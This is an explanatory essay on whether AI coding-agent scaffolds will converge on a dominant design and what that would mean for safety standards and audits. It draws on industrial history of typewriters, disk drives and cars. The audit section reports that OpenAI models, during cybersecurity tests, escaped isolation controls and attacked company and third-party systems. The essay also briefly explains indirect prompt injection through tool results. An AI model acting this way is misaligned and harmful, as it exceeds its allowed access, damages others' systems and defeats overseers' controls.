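# Will AI agent architectures converge on a dominant design, and what would that mean for safety standards?

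## What is an AI agent's architecture, and what would convergence look like?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The model only turns text into text, so the software has to assemble the text the model reads, execute the commands it requests, and keep records. Engineers call this software the scaffold or the harness. Some reserve "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that uses them. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that agents rebuild those instructions and definitions during the run, so either word can refer to the whole program.

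An agent's architecture is how its parts divide the work and connect to one another, and it has a large effect on results. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% inside a scaffold called OpenCode and 12% inside another called Cursor. Fifty tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely, but in a separate test on reproducing published research, GPT-4o also did better with a scaffold made for the job, solving 21.5% of the hard tasks compared with 6.7% with a general one. Most evidence of this kind concerns coding agents, which read and change software. It is still a hypothesis that the same parts matter equally in agents for other work.

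### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains the loop inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by following one short request to fix the failing tests in a program file called auth.ts. Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes similar stages inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gives more detail on what the model receives.

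Before the model runs, the scaffold assembles its input. This includes general instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, any standing instructions from the user, and finally the user's request. In Codex, each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

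The model then returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. For auth.ts, it first requests the command that runs the project's tests. This request is only structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, and the command has not run yet.

The scaffold can use that gap to check the request. Claude Code checks each request against rules that let some tools run automatically, block others, and require approval for the rest. Approval can come from software instead of a person. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a mode, now the default in interactive sessions, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. If a request is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An approved command may run inside a sandbox, which limits the files and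 network addresses it can reach. The sandbox can cover less than a user expects. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

The tests run and three fail. The scaffold appends this output to the input and calls the model again. On the second turn, the model outputs a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it returns a plain message with no tool request, and the loop stops. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit.

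Each new call to the model includes the history so far, so the input grows toward the limit of the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. Past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Claude Code does the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. A user who forbids something at the start of a long session therefore cannot rely on that instruction remaining in the history.

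Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine as it runs. It also copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but these copies can't reverse an action on a remote database. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the log outside the loop, and anyone with access to the log can reconstruct the whole run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

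*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the same cycle in general form. At step *t*, the agent takes an observation *o* from its environment and retrieves relevant memory *m*. The model proposes an action by sampling from a probability distribution that depends on *o* and *m*. A verifier checks the proposed action, and if it passes, the scaffold executes it, which changes the environment and the memory for step *t* + 1. Because the check happens between proposal and execution, a developer can make it stricter or looser without changing the model.

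### The layers

Each part of this process is a layer, and agents could converge on one layer while still differing on the others. Two source-code studies show how much agents can differ. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines 13 open-source coding agents, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps the parts of five.

| Layer | What it does | An example of variety or agreement | Study |
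|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | Gemini CLI natively supports only Google's models; OpenCode connects to 22 providers | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |
| Loop | Calls the model, routes its requests, stops the run | Seven agents mainly repeat one simple cycle; Moatless Tools searches a tree of possible actions | Rombaut |
| Tools | Define the actions open to the model | mini-swe-agent has one tool; Moatless Tools has up to 37 | Rombaut |
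| Context management | Selects and shortens what the model reads | Codex summarises a long history; mini-swe-agent crashes when the window overflows | Rombaut |
| Memory and session record | Keeps knowledge between sessions and a log of each run | Codex adds lines to a text file; OpenCode uses a database | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |
| Permissions and sandbox | Limit what the agent may do and what its commands can reach | Codex isolates commands through the operating system; OpenCode checks permissions but has no sandbox | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |
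| Tool protocol | Sets message rules between agents and outside tools | All five agents support the same protocol, MCP | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |
| Agent-to-agent protocol | Sets message rules by which separate agents exchange work | Five agents can start helper agents, each through its own internal mechanism | Rombaut |

The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of choice. Gertler and colleagues divide the scaffold into eight components, Ben Sghaier and colleagues into ten, and Rombaut compares agents along twelve dimensions. The layers also affect one another, since developers train some models to work with a particular scaffold.

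Whether agent architectures seem to have converged depends heavily on how closely one looks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a single six-phase loop that Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, OpenClaw, share "at a macro level". Rombaut, working from individual files and lines of code, found seven strategies just for shortening context. Some of the broad agreement also follows from the definition of an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop and context management as essential to any harness, so finding them everywhere is weak evidence that designs have moved closer together. All five agents also fit the ten-part map, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues built it from those same agents and left out any component that appeared in only one.

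### Four meanings of convergence

People who say that agents are converging may mean that developers use similar ideas, that products share code, that products connect through the same interfaces, or that one supplier has most of the users. A dominant design is the architecture that most producers in a category adopt and later vary only in detail. It requires similar ideas, but not shared code or a single large supplier.

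Similar ideas can spread by imitation or arise separately. Five of the 13 agents Rombaut examines edit files by having the model quote an exact piece of existing text and supply its replacement. Rombaut calls this a common discovery by independent teams, but elsewhere allows that some of them copied a successful design. Teams that implement the same idea separately may not share programming mistakes, but they will share any weakness in the idea itself. For example, every agent that feeds tool results back to its model gives attackers a way to hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and two agents can both be vulnerable to it without sharing any code.

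Agents that share code also share its mistakes. The developers of DARS-Agent copied and modified the code of the earlier SWE-agent, and Rombaut notes that a repair to either project no longer reaches the other. A copy can also come to differ from the original in the parts that matter most for safety. Alibaba's Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, and its developers then replaced the component that enforces permissions. Agents can also share individual components rather than a whole program. Codex and Claude Code, which compete with each other, both rely on the same two isolation tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on Apple computers. A flaw in bubblewrap could weaken both products, even if the rest of their code is different.

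Shared interfaces specify how parts connect, but not how each part works internally. The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same principle within the company's hosted service, where fixed interfaces between the session log, the loop and the sandbox let engineers replace any of the three without disturbing the others. For safety, a common interface provides a common place to log or block an action, whichever agent requested it, but it does not ensure that the parts on either side are safe. Codex, for example, accepts tools through MCP but does not sandbox them, so an agent can follow the protocol correctly while calling a tool with no effective limits.

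Market share is separate from similarity of design. One supplier could serve most users while its smaller rivals pursue very different designs, or dozens of suppliers could split the market and sell nearly identical products. The source-code studies do not measure market share. Rombaut uses stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site, as a stand-in for adoption, but a star is like a bookmark and does not show that anyone runs the software. Concentration matters for safety because one release can change the behaviour of very many agents at once. Ben Sghaier and colleagues show Qwen Code installing an update without user action. When a popular product updates this way, both fixes and new faults spread quickly.

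### Standards, audits and correlated failures

A safety standard is an agreed requirement, meant to limit harm, that someone can check a product or an organisation against. A standard for agents might require human approval before an agent deletes files, or a complete log of every command. Such rules are easier to write when every agent has an approval step and a log. They also need terms precise enough to distinguish different dangers. Gertler and colleagues give the example of permissions and sandboxes, which fail independently. A process inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the work stored there, and a strict approval policy cannot contain a process that has already escaped. A rule that required only "a security layer" would let a developer guard against one of these failures and ignore the other.

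An audit is an examination of the evidence that a product or organisation meets such requirements, and its value depends on what the auditor examined. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and some third-party systems. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI later found, in an evaluation designed after the incident, that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under the scaffold and instructions of a released product. The figure comes from one evaluation, but a difference that large means that an audit of the model alone would miss much of what determines the agent's behaviour. An auditor has to examine a specific combination of model, scaffold and settings, and scaffolds change fast. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week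 during the period Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied.

Similarity between agents could reduce some of this work, because an auditor who has examined a component once might rely on the result wherever the same component appears. This works only for the components that agents share. An audit of the permission component in Gemini CLI would not cover the one that replaced it in Qwen Code, even though Qwen Code is descended from Gemini CLI.

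Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent chance would produce, usually through a shared cause. Suppose two agents each fail on one task in 100. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task about once in 10,000 tasks. If a single defect in a shared component causes all the failures, they will fail together on one task in 100, and using one agent to check the other's work adds no protection. The shared cause could be a model, copied code, a protocol or a common design idea. It could also be that the task is hard for any system, so joint failure does not by itself prove that two agents have the same architecture. When many products are built alike, one audit can cover them all, but a flaw it misses can affect them all.

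Whether convergence would help or harm safety therefore depends on when products converge on one design, whether the scaffolds and protocols of AI agents are doing so now, and whether stronger models could undo any convergence so far. If the designs do converge, it also depends on whether safety standards become easier to write, whether one audit can serve many products, and how often agents built alike fail together.

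## What is a dominant design, and when does one emerge?

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s from a study of the car industry. In their account, a new industry produces many kinds of product until one design wins, and firms then compete mainly to make it more cheaply. Other researchers have since applied the idea to products ranging from typewriters to hearing implants. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed these studies and found agreement that producers widely adopt the design and that competition changes at about the time it appears. Researchers disagree about what makes a design win, which part of the product to examine, and whether the design causes the change in competition or results from it.

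### Three phases of an industry

Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes three phases: fluid, transitional and specific. Each phase covers both a product and the process that makes it, because a change in one often forces a change in the other.

In the fluid phase, the product is often crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something that a small group of buyers badly wants. Firms do not yet know which features will matter most, so their research goes in many directions. They learn mainly from users, and they rely on skilled workers and general-purpose equipment that can easily switch to a new version. In the transitional phase, firms understand the uses better, and at least one design sells well enough to justify automating some of the work. The specific phase starts when a dominant design emerges. Utterback's examples of dominant designs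 include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the standardised diesel locomotive.

| | Fluid | Transitional | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete on | What the product can do | Variety of products | Cost |
| Product line | Diverse, often made to order | At least one stable design | Mostly standard products |
| Main innovations | Frequent major changes to the product | Major changes to the production process | Small, cumulative improvements |
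| Equipment | General-purpose | Partly automated | Special-purpose, mostly automatic |
| New technology often comes from | Users | Manufacturers | Suppliers |
| Competitors | Few, with unstable market shares | Many, then fewer once a dominant design appears | Few, with stable market shares |

Several pressures shift innovation from the product to the process of making it. Firms make the obvious improvements early, and later ones are harder to find and harder for customers to notice. Customers grow used to a familiar design, and a standard product is easier to distribute and maintain. Once many firms sell much the same thing, they compete on price, and a firm with large sales can spread the cost of specialized machinery over many units. That machinery then makes the product harder to change. Even a minor alteration can require others throughout the factory, so a change that will probably bring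 only a small benefit is hard to justify.

Part of this reasoning applies poorly to AI agents. A company can copy software for almost nothing and has no factory to rebuild when the design changes. The closest equivalent may be the cost of retraining a model to work with a new scaffold.

### A repeating cycle

Abernathy and Utterback expected a dominant design to emerge once in the life of a product. Anderson and Tushman's *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) describes a cycle instead. It begins with a discontinuity, a technical change large enough to reopen competition between basic designs. In the era of ferment that follows, versions of the new technology compete with one another and with the old technology. When one version becomes dominant, an era of incremental change begins, and firms refine that version until the next discontinuity.

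A discontinuity can build on firms' existing skills or make them obsolete. Anderson and Tushman expected that when skills became obsolete, ferment would last longer and newcomers would introduce the eventual dominant design. They tested these ideas on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). Both the length of ferment and the type of firm that introduced the standard depended on how the discontinuity affected existing skills. Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally followed each discontinuity.

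In all three industries, the first version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design. The dominant design also lagged behind the best technical performance of its time, and sales peaked only after it emerged. If agents follow the same pattern, the agent with the highest benchmark score is a poor guide to the design that most producers will adopt.

Anderson and Tushman also found that most technical progress came during ferment, which suggests that settling on a design early may slow progress. Hard disk drives are a partial counterexample. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suárez and Utterback, 1996) reports that drives could hold about 450 tracks of data per inch of disk radius in 1983, when the dominant design was taking shape, and 4,500 by 1994. The inflation-adjusted cost per megabyte fell from about $22 in 1984 to $3.30 in 1990. Manufacturers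 kept the basic arrangement of the drive and improved its components, so convergence on an architecture need not stop rapid progress in its parts.

Anderson and Tushman, as quoted by Murmann and Frenken, define a dominant design partly by market share. A single configuration, or a narrow range of configurations, must account for over 50% of new product sales and keep a 50% share for at least four years. For a production technology, the test counts new installations instead of sales. A design that first passed half of new agent sales in December 2026 could not meet this test before December 2030. The test also requires sales figures for each design, which the source-code studies lack.

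### Why one design wins

One explanation is that the winning design is the best technical compromise. In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms*, Suárez and Utterback (1995) note that such a design meets the needs of many groups of users, even though a custom product might suit any one group better. On this account, the design causes the change in competition, because other producers have to imitate it or lose customers.

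Economists have often pointed instead to economies of scale. A firm with an early lead can make its product more cheaply, and its lower price attracts more buyers. But Suárez and Utterback think scale usually matters most after a design has won. Before then, many firms each make a different version in small numbers, so none has much scale to exploit.

They make an exception for products with network effects, which become more valuable as more people adopt them or compatible products. A fax machine, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Even an accidental early lead can then grow until nearly everyone uses the leading product, because each new user gives the next one another reason to choose it.

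Firms can also create such a lead through bargaining. JVC, the company behind the VHS video format, entered the market late and lagged technically until the mid-1970s. It formed alliances with other manufacturers, while Sony avoided them for its rival format, Betamax. Suárez and Utterback cite research that credits JVC's victory mainly to these alliances. Governments can also determine which design becomes dominant, by approving a standard or by buying one design in large quantities early on. The US communications regulator, for example, established RCA's television design as dominant when it approved the company's broadcast standard. Murmann and Frenken report that designs for very complex products, such as nuclear power stations and flight simulators, emerged from negotiation among the many parties with a stake in them.

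The reason a design became dominant limits what one can infer from its success. A design that won as the best compromise probably serves most buyers fairly well, but one that won through an early lead or an alliance may have beaten a better rival. The winner need not be safe in any of these cases unless buyers, producers or governments made safety a condition, so if one agent design came to dominate, its popularity would be weak evidence of its safety.

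### Core parts and interfaces

Researchers have applied the term "dominant design" to whole products, such as typewriters, and to single components, such as the recording heads of video recorders. For cars alone, they have named the petrol engine, the V-8 engine and the closed steel body. Murmann and Frenken try to resolve this inconsistency by treating a product as a nested hierarchy of parts. An aeroplane contains wings, a wing contains flaps, and a flap contains rivets and a skin. Each level can go through its own cycle of variety and convergence, so one level can have a dominant design while designs at another level keep changing.

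Murmann and Frenken borrow the concept of pleiotropy from biology to decide which parts of a product matter most. A part's pleiotropy is the number of functions it affects, just as a gene's pleiotropy is the number of traits it affects. Parts with high pleiotropy form the core, and the rest are peripheral. A core part is hard to change successfully because improving one function can worsen others. Suppose a change is equally likely to help or harm each function, independently of the rest. Changing a part that affects one function will help that function half the time, but changing a core part that affects five will help all five only once in 32 attempts. A change can be worthwhile without helping all five, but the risk of offsetting losses still grows with the number of functions.

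Murmann and Frenken define a dominant design as existing when most designs in a class use the same technologies for the core parts. Designers then look for improvements mainly in the other parts, so they consider far fewer options. For example, early glider builders experimented with nine features, including the number of wings and the position of the tail. Multiplying the options for each feature gives 12,960,000 possible gliders. Fixing only the number, configuration, placement and angle of the wings leaves 6,000.

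An interface can also be a core part, because changing it affects the parts on both sides. Murmann and Frenken accept that a dominant design exists as long as most products use the same interface, even if the parts it connects come in hundreds of varieties. Convergence on an interface can increase the variety of parts while reducing competition among makers of complete products, as happened with the IBM System/360, a mainframe computer. Its fixed interfaces let other firms make compatible parts, and the number of publicly traded firms assembling subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980. Over the same period, fewer firms seem to have entered the market for complete mainframes.

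### Which parts of an agent are core?

The same method can give a rough answer for agents. In the matrix below, a dot means that replacing the part with a different version would usually change how well the agent performs the function. The dots are judgements based on how the parts work, not measurements.

| Part | Completing tasks | Speed and cost | Handling long tasks | Limiting damage | Allowing later review | Using outside tools | Total |
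|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | 5 |
| Loop | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | 5 |
| Context management | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | 4 |
| Tool definitions | ● | ● | | ● | | | 3 |
| Tool protocol | | | | ● | ● | ● | 3 |
| Memory and session record | | | ● | | ● | | 2 |
| Permissions and sandbox | | ● | | ● | | | 2 |

The model, the loop and context management have the highest totals. Replacing a simple loop with one that searches a tree of possible actions may help the agent solve more tasks, but it also increases the number of model calls and makes the agent's record harder to follow. Context management affects both how well the agent performs and how much damage it can do, because shortening the history can remove a user's earlier instruction not to do something.

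Permissions and sandboxes have one of the lowest pleiotropy totals, although they are among the most important parts for safety. Pleiotropy is a count of how many functions a part affects, not a measure of how much harm its failure would cause. Designers keep experimenting with peripheral parts after the core has settled, so agents could converge on a core and still have very different permission systems. A dominant design would then leave open some of the questions that matter most for a safety standard.

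The totals also depend on how one divides the functions. Splitting "limiting damage" into protecting files, protecting passwords and preventing attacks on other computers would give permissions and sandboxes a higher total. The tool protocol's position depends on the level of the hierarchy. Inside a single agent, it affects three functions. In the larger system of agents, tools and online services, most connections pass through it, so it would probably count as core there. Murmann and Frenken ask researchers to avoid this ambiguity by naming the levels immediately above and below the one they study.

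### Dominant designs and the survival of firms

If a dominant design changes competition, it should affect which firms survive. Suárez and Utterback tested this in six industries. For each industry, they explained their general model to an expert who had not seen their data, and asked the expert to name the dominant design and the year it was introduced. They then checked the year against published sources. Among firms that had survived to a given period, those that entered before the dominant design were less likely to fail in that period than those that entered later.

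This result has at least one rival explanation. Steven Klepper, an economist who studied how industries evolve, argued that early and experienced firms survive more often because they have had longer to learn to do research and development. They could outlast later entrants even if no design became dominant. The experts also knew how each industry had turned out, which may have led them to choose the designs of firms that survived.

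Christensen and colleagues reduced the reliance on expert judgement by recording the technologies in each firm's disk drives, year by year, from 1975 to 1990. They identified four features that became standard:

- a sealed, dust-free housing for the whole drive, called the Winchester architecture
- a flat motor under the disks
- a swinging arm, driven by a continuously adjustable motor, to position the heads that read and write data
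- control electronics built into the drive

IBM, Seagate, Shugart and Quantum each contributed one of these innovations, but another firm, Maxtor, was the first to combine all four in one drive, in 1983. All 17 drive makers active in 1976 had failed or sold themselves to another company by 1990, and 100 of the 124 later entrants also failed. Firms that adopted the key elements of the dominant design were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored it.

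Firms that entered many years before the dominant design were more likely to fail than firms that entered just before it. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the earliest firms had learned to make many different drives in small numbers, which prepared them poorly for mass production. They also found that survival depended most on adopting the sealed housing and the built-in electronics, which changed how the parts worked together. A firm's choice of individual components had no significant effect. These results fit the view that some shared parts matter much more than others, but they do not fully establish cause, since firms already in trouble may have been too weak to adopt the new design.

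A wave of company failures does not prove that a dominant design has emerged. In *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue that firms often begin leaving an industry long before one does. They see a key cause in a single product that sells unexpectedly well and forces competitors to decide how to respond. Klepper and Simons compared several explanations for such shakeouts in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, they disputed some of the dominant designs that Utterback and Suárez had named. If many agent companies closed in the next few years, the reasons could be unrelated to a common architecture.

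### Which products converge?

Studies that start from a known dominant design cannot show how often products fail to converge on one. *The emergence of dominant designs* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2006) covers 63 categories of office products and consumer durables, such as household appliances. It estimates the probability that a category ever gets a dominant design and the time until one emerges.

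Their method, a split-population hazard model, allows for categories that never converge. Let *p* be the probability that a category will eventually have a dominant design. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that a category of this kind is still without one after *t* years. The total probability of seeing no dominant design after *t* years is then:

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*(*t*)

The first term covers categories that will never converge, and the second covers those that will converge but have not yet. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.6 and *S*(10) is 0.25. After ten years, 55% of categories would still have no dominant design. About 73% of these would never have one, and the rest would develop one later. AI agents, whose architectures still differ, could belong to either group.

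Some conditions that made a dominant design more likely did not make it arrive sooner. A dash in the table means that Srinivasan and colleagues do not list that relationship among their main findings.

| Condition | Dominant design more likely | Dominant design sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators cannot easily keep the profits from their inventions (weak appropriability) | Yes | Yes |
| The product differs little from earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
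| Network effects are weak | Yes | – |
| Firms invest heavily in research and development | Yes | – |
| Many firms supply, sell or add to the product | – | Yes |
| The market sets the standard, not an official body | – | Yes |

The finding on network effects is surprising because many researchers treat strong network effects as a main cause of convergence. One possible explanation is that when network effects are strong, more depends on which design wins, so firms may support their own designs for longer and buyers may wait to avoid choosing the loser. Network effects could then make a dominant design less likely to emerge, but harder to displace if it does. The finding also comes from comparing product categories, which may differ in other ways. The sample consists of office products and consumer durables, so applying the results to agents assumes that agents follow a similar pattern.

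Some products converge on a dominant design and later diverge. In one study that Murmann and Frenken review, helicopters and microcomputers became less varied, but aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Both then became more varied as they came to serve a wider range of uses. Agents may diverge in the same way, since a design that suits programming might not suit customer service or laboratory work.

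### Recognising a dominant design

Different definitions can give different answers for the same market. Abernathy required a dominant design to spread almost completely through an industry, while Anderson and Tushman required only half of new sales. Murmann and Frenken prefer to treat dominance as a matter of degree. They allow thresholds from 50% down to 20%, as long as researchers state which one they used, and they also suggest measures of variety such as the Herfindahl index. This index is the sum of the squared market shares:

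*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If four designs each have 25% of the market, *H* is 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *H* is 0.52. The index shows how concentrated the market is, but someone must still decide when two designs are different enough to count separately. Depending on the level of detail used, that decision could make every product its own design or group them all as one.

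Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can recognise a dominant design while it is emerging. Anderson and Tushman hold that it can be known only in retrospect, but Utterback reports four signs proposed by George White. A future dominant design may remove a basic technical limit without adding a severe new one, make improvements to other parts more valuable, open new markets, or build on existing operations instead of replacing them. A simple agent loop seems to show the second sign, because a better model makes the same loop more useful. But many failed designs could have shown these signs too, so the list needs testing against them as well as against designs that became dominant.

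Disk drives show that early adoption can be a misleading guide to which features will become part of a dominant design. IBM introduced the Winchester architecture in 1973, but only 1% of the drives introduced in 1975 used it, and 12% of those introduced in 1980. By 1985, 88% did. Many firms also adopted stepper motors, which were cheaper and moved the heads in fixed steps, and 42% of new drives had one in 1982. By 1987 the vast majority of new drives used the older type of motor again, because fixed steps could not keep the heads aligned with closely packed tracks as the disks expanded and contracted with temperature.

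## How did typewriters, cars and other products settle on a design?

In the early 1890s, typewriters differed in how they printed, how many keys they had and whether the typist could see the words. By 1920, almost every maker imitated one machine, the Underwood No. 5. American cars also went from several basic designs to one, but European cars kept much of their variety. Some products converged on a design and later diverged again.

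### Typewriters

The Remington No. 1, which went on sale in 1874, was roughly the fiftieth writing machine invented. In *The User-friendly Typewriter*, Campbell-Kelly attributes its success to printing legibly and faster than an experienced copyist, who could write 25 words a minute. But it had serious faults. It printed only capitals, and its type bars, the metal arms that carry the letters, struck the paper from underneath, so typists couldn't see a line until they had typed four more, unless they stopped to lift the carriage.

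Rival makers tried many ways to avoid these faults, partly because Remington's patents kept them from copying its solutions. The table lists the main choices and the combination that eventually became standard.

| Design choice | Versions on sale | Underwood No. 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the letters | Separate type bars; a single wheel, cylinder or shuttle | Type bars |
| Where the letter strikes | Under, on top of or in front of the roller that holds the paper | In front |
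| How to type capitals | Separate keys for capitals; one shift key; two shift keys | One shift key |
| Rows of keys | Three, four or more | Four |
| Inking | Ribbon, ink roller or ink pad | Ribbon |

Typists' skills helped decide the design of the keyboard. In 1888, Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the keys, easily beat Louis Taub in a public speed contest in Cincinnati. McGurrin's machine had a shift key, while Taub's had separate keys for capitals. In *The Typewriter Industry*, Engler (1969) treats the contest as settling the choice between the two designs. McGurrin also typed with ten fingers and Taub with four, so the contest was not a clean comparison of the keyboards. But typing without looking depends on memorising the keys, and a shift key leaves far fewer to memorise.

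Visible typing took longer. The Columbia Bar-Lock, patented in 1889–91, struck the paper from the front, but its type bars blocked the view of anyone who sat too far back. The Oliver stacked its type bars on either side of the printing point, which left the whole page in view but limited the number of characters. Franz Wagner, an engineer who had earlier designed a rival to the Remington, found a better arrangement, in which the type bars lay low in front of the paper and the ribbon rose only at the moment of impact. The bars also gathered speed as they moved, so the keys needed only a light press.

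Wagner's machine reached the market in 1897 as the Underwood No. 1, and the No. 5 followed in 1900. By 1920, according to Engler, the No. 5 sold as many units as all other firms' typewriters combined. As with Maxtor's disk drive, the advantage came from combining features that others had introduced separately, including front striking, the shift key and the four-row keyboard.

The leading firms were slow to respond. Remington and several competitors had merged in 1893 into the Union Typewriter Company, which had most of the market and little reason to abandon a design that sold. Four brothers named Smith, who had joined the merger, left in 1903 because they thought Union was neglecting visible typing, and founded a company to make a front-striking machine. The Royal Typewriter Company, founded in 1904, kept the front strike and improved the linkage between key and type bar. By 1923, according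 to a trade history, every manufacturer accepted the principle of visible typing.

Most rivals stayed in business for some time after the winning design appeared. Engler counts 89 American typewriter companies in 1909, nine years after the launch of the Underwood No. 5, and many more entered before 1915. Four firms came to dominate in the 1920s, with about 80% of sales by value. Underwood, which had originated the dominant design, was one of them, but it was so pleased with the No. 5 that it delayed a successor, and Royal had taken the lead by 1938.

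Campbell-Kelly thinks that extensive sharing of patents also helped make typewriters alike, although nobody has traced those agreements in detail. Users then resisted some departures from the common design. Two developers spent about $500,000 between 1904 and 1909 on a quiet typewriter that pressed the type against the paper instead of striking it. Remington and Underwood later sold versions, but neither sold well. Campbell-Kelly suggests that typists did not want to give up a touch they knew, and that one quiet machine made little difference in a noisy office.

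Electric typewriters eventually displaced manual ones. Their share of office typewriter sales rose from 14% in 1948 to 50% in 1956 and 76.5% in 1967. In 1961 IBM introduced the Selectric, which printed from a single rotating ball. Earlier single-element machines had lost to type-bar machines around 1900 because they were slower, and the electric mechanism removed that disadvantage. A design that loses can therefore become competitive again when another part of the product improves.

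### QWERTY, an interface that outlived the machine

The QWERTY layout, an interface between the typist and the machine, has a different history from the Underwood. Christopher Sholes, the main inventor of the Remington, first arranged the letters alphabetically. In his prototype, neighbouring type bars jammed when a typist struck common pairs of letters quickly, so he moved those letters apart. Later typewriters jammed less, and the Selectric had no type bars at all, but they kept the layout, and so did computers.

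Typewriter makers could change the layout very cheaply by attaching the letters to different type bars. The Hammond and Blickensderfer companies did so and sold a layout called the Ideal, whose main row held the ten letters DHIATENSOR. Customers still asked for QWERTY, and both firms supplied it.

Paul David, an economic historian, made the history of the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Employers bought QWERTY typewriters because trained typists knew the layout. Typists learned it, and teachers taught it, because employers had those machines. Manufacturers had no buyers for other layouts. Each group made a sensible choice given what the others were doing, so a better layout could fail even if everyone would have gained by switching together.

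The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that QWERTY survived because it was good enough. As Campbell-Kelly summarises their argument, the alternatives offered too little benefit to justify the cost of switching. The main alternative was a layout that the psychologist August Dvorak patented in the 1930s after systematic research. Dvorak claimed large gains, but the US Navy gave the layout a modest trial during the Second World War and did not adopt it. In the 1980s, Donald Norman and Diane Fisher compared the layouts in a computer simulation and found that Dvorak's was 5–10% better than QWERTY, which was better than an alphabetical layout by a similar amount.

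If a typist lost four weeks of output to retraining, a 5% gain in output would make up the loss in 80 weeks, and a 10% gain in 40. An office that kept its typists for years might come out ahead. But the typist's next employer would probably have QWERTY machines, and the office's next recruit would probably know only QWERTY. David's argument depends on these further disadvantages of switching alone. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the gain would be too small even so. Deciding between them would require knowing what a coordinated switch would have cost, and the simulation measures only the benefit.

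Campbell-Kelly adds a reason for caution about both accounts. Most rival layouts had not been seriously tested, so their failure is poor evidence that lock-in defeats good designs. On either account, though, switching costs kept people using a layout that was not the fastest. Users bore those costs, and a manufacturer could do little to reduce them.

### Cars

Buyers in 1905 could choose steam, electric or petrol cars, with three wheels or four and with open or closed bodies. The National Academies' *The Evolution of Technology* describes how American makers settled the design in a rough order, starting with the type of fuel because it determined so much else. Once petrol had become the standard, engineers concentrated on the number and arrangement of cylinders, then on materials and refinements. Ford built models with two, four and six cylinders before choosing four for the Model T, launched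 in 1908.

The body took longer to settle than the engine. Electric lights became standard at Ford in 1915, and closed steel bodies arrived in 1925. The closed body led buyers to compare cars on roominess, comfort and a smooth ride, where they had once wanted cheap and reliable transport. The Model T had been a dominant design for almost 20 years. From 1948 to 1970, a different design dominated the American market: a roomy car with a large V-8 engine at the front, rear-wheel drive and automatic transmission. Researchers who name the petrol engine, the closed body and the V-8 as dominant designs are partly describing different levels of the car's design and partly describing different decades.

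Changing a settled design was expensive. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in the 1920s, it closed its production facilities for nine months, scrapped many machines and bought 4,500 new ones. General Motors took over as market leader. Most of the disruption was in the Ford plants that made engines and components. Ford's assembly plants, which still used flexible methods, needed little alteration.

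In Europe, no dominant design emerged in most of the car's major systems. Tariffs separated the national markets, and taxes favoured different engines in different countries. Britain's horsepower tax encouraged engines with narrow cylinders and a long stroke. European buyers were also fewer and more interested in performance, so a maker could win customers with unusual engineering. Tariffs don't fully explain the variety, which persisted long after the Common Market had lowered them. The American convergence on one design therefore depended on one large market of buyers who wanted similar things, not just on the design's technical merit.

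### The dispute over the car shakeout

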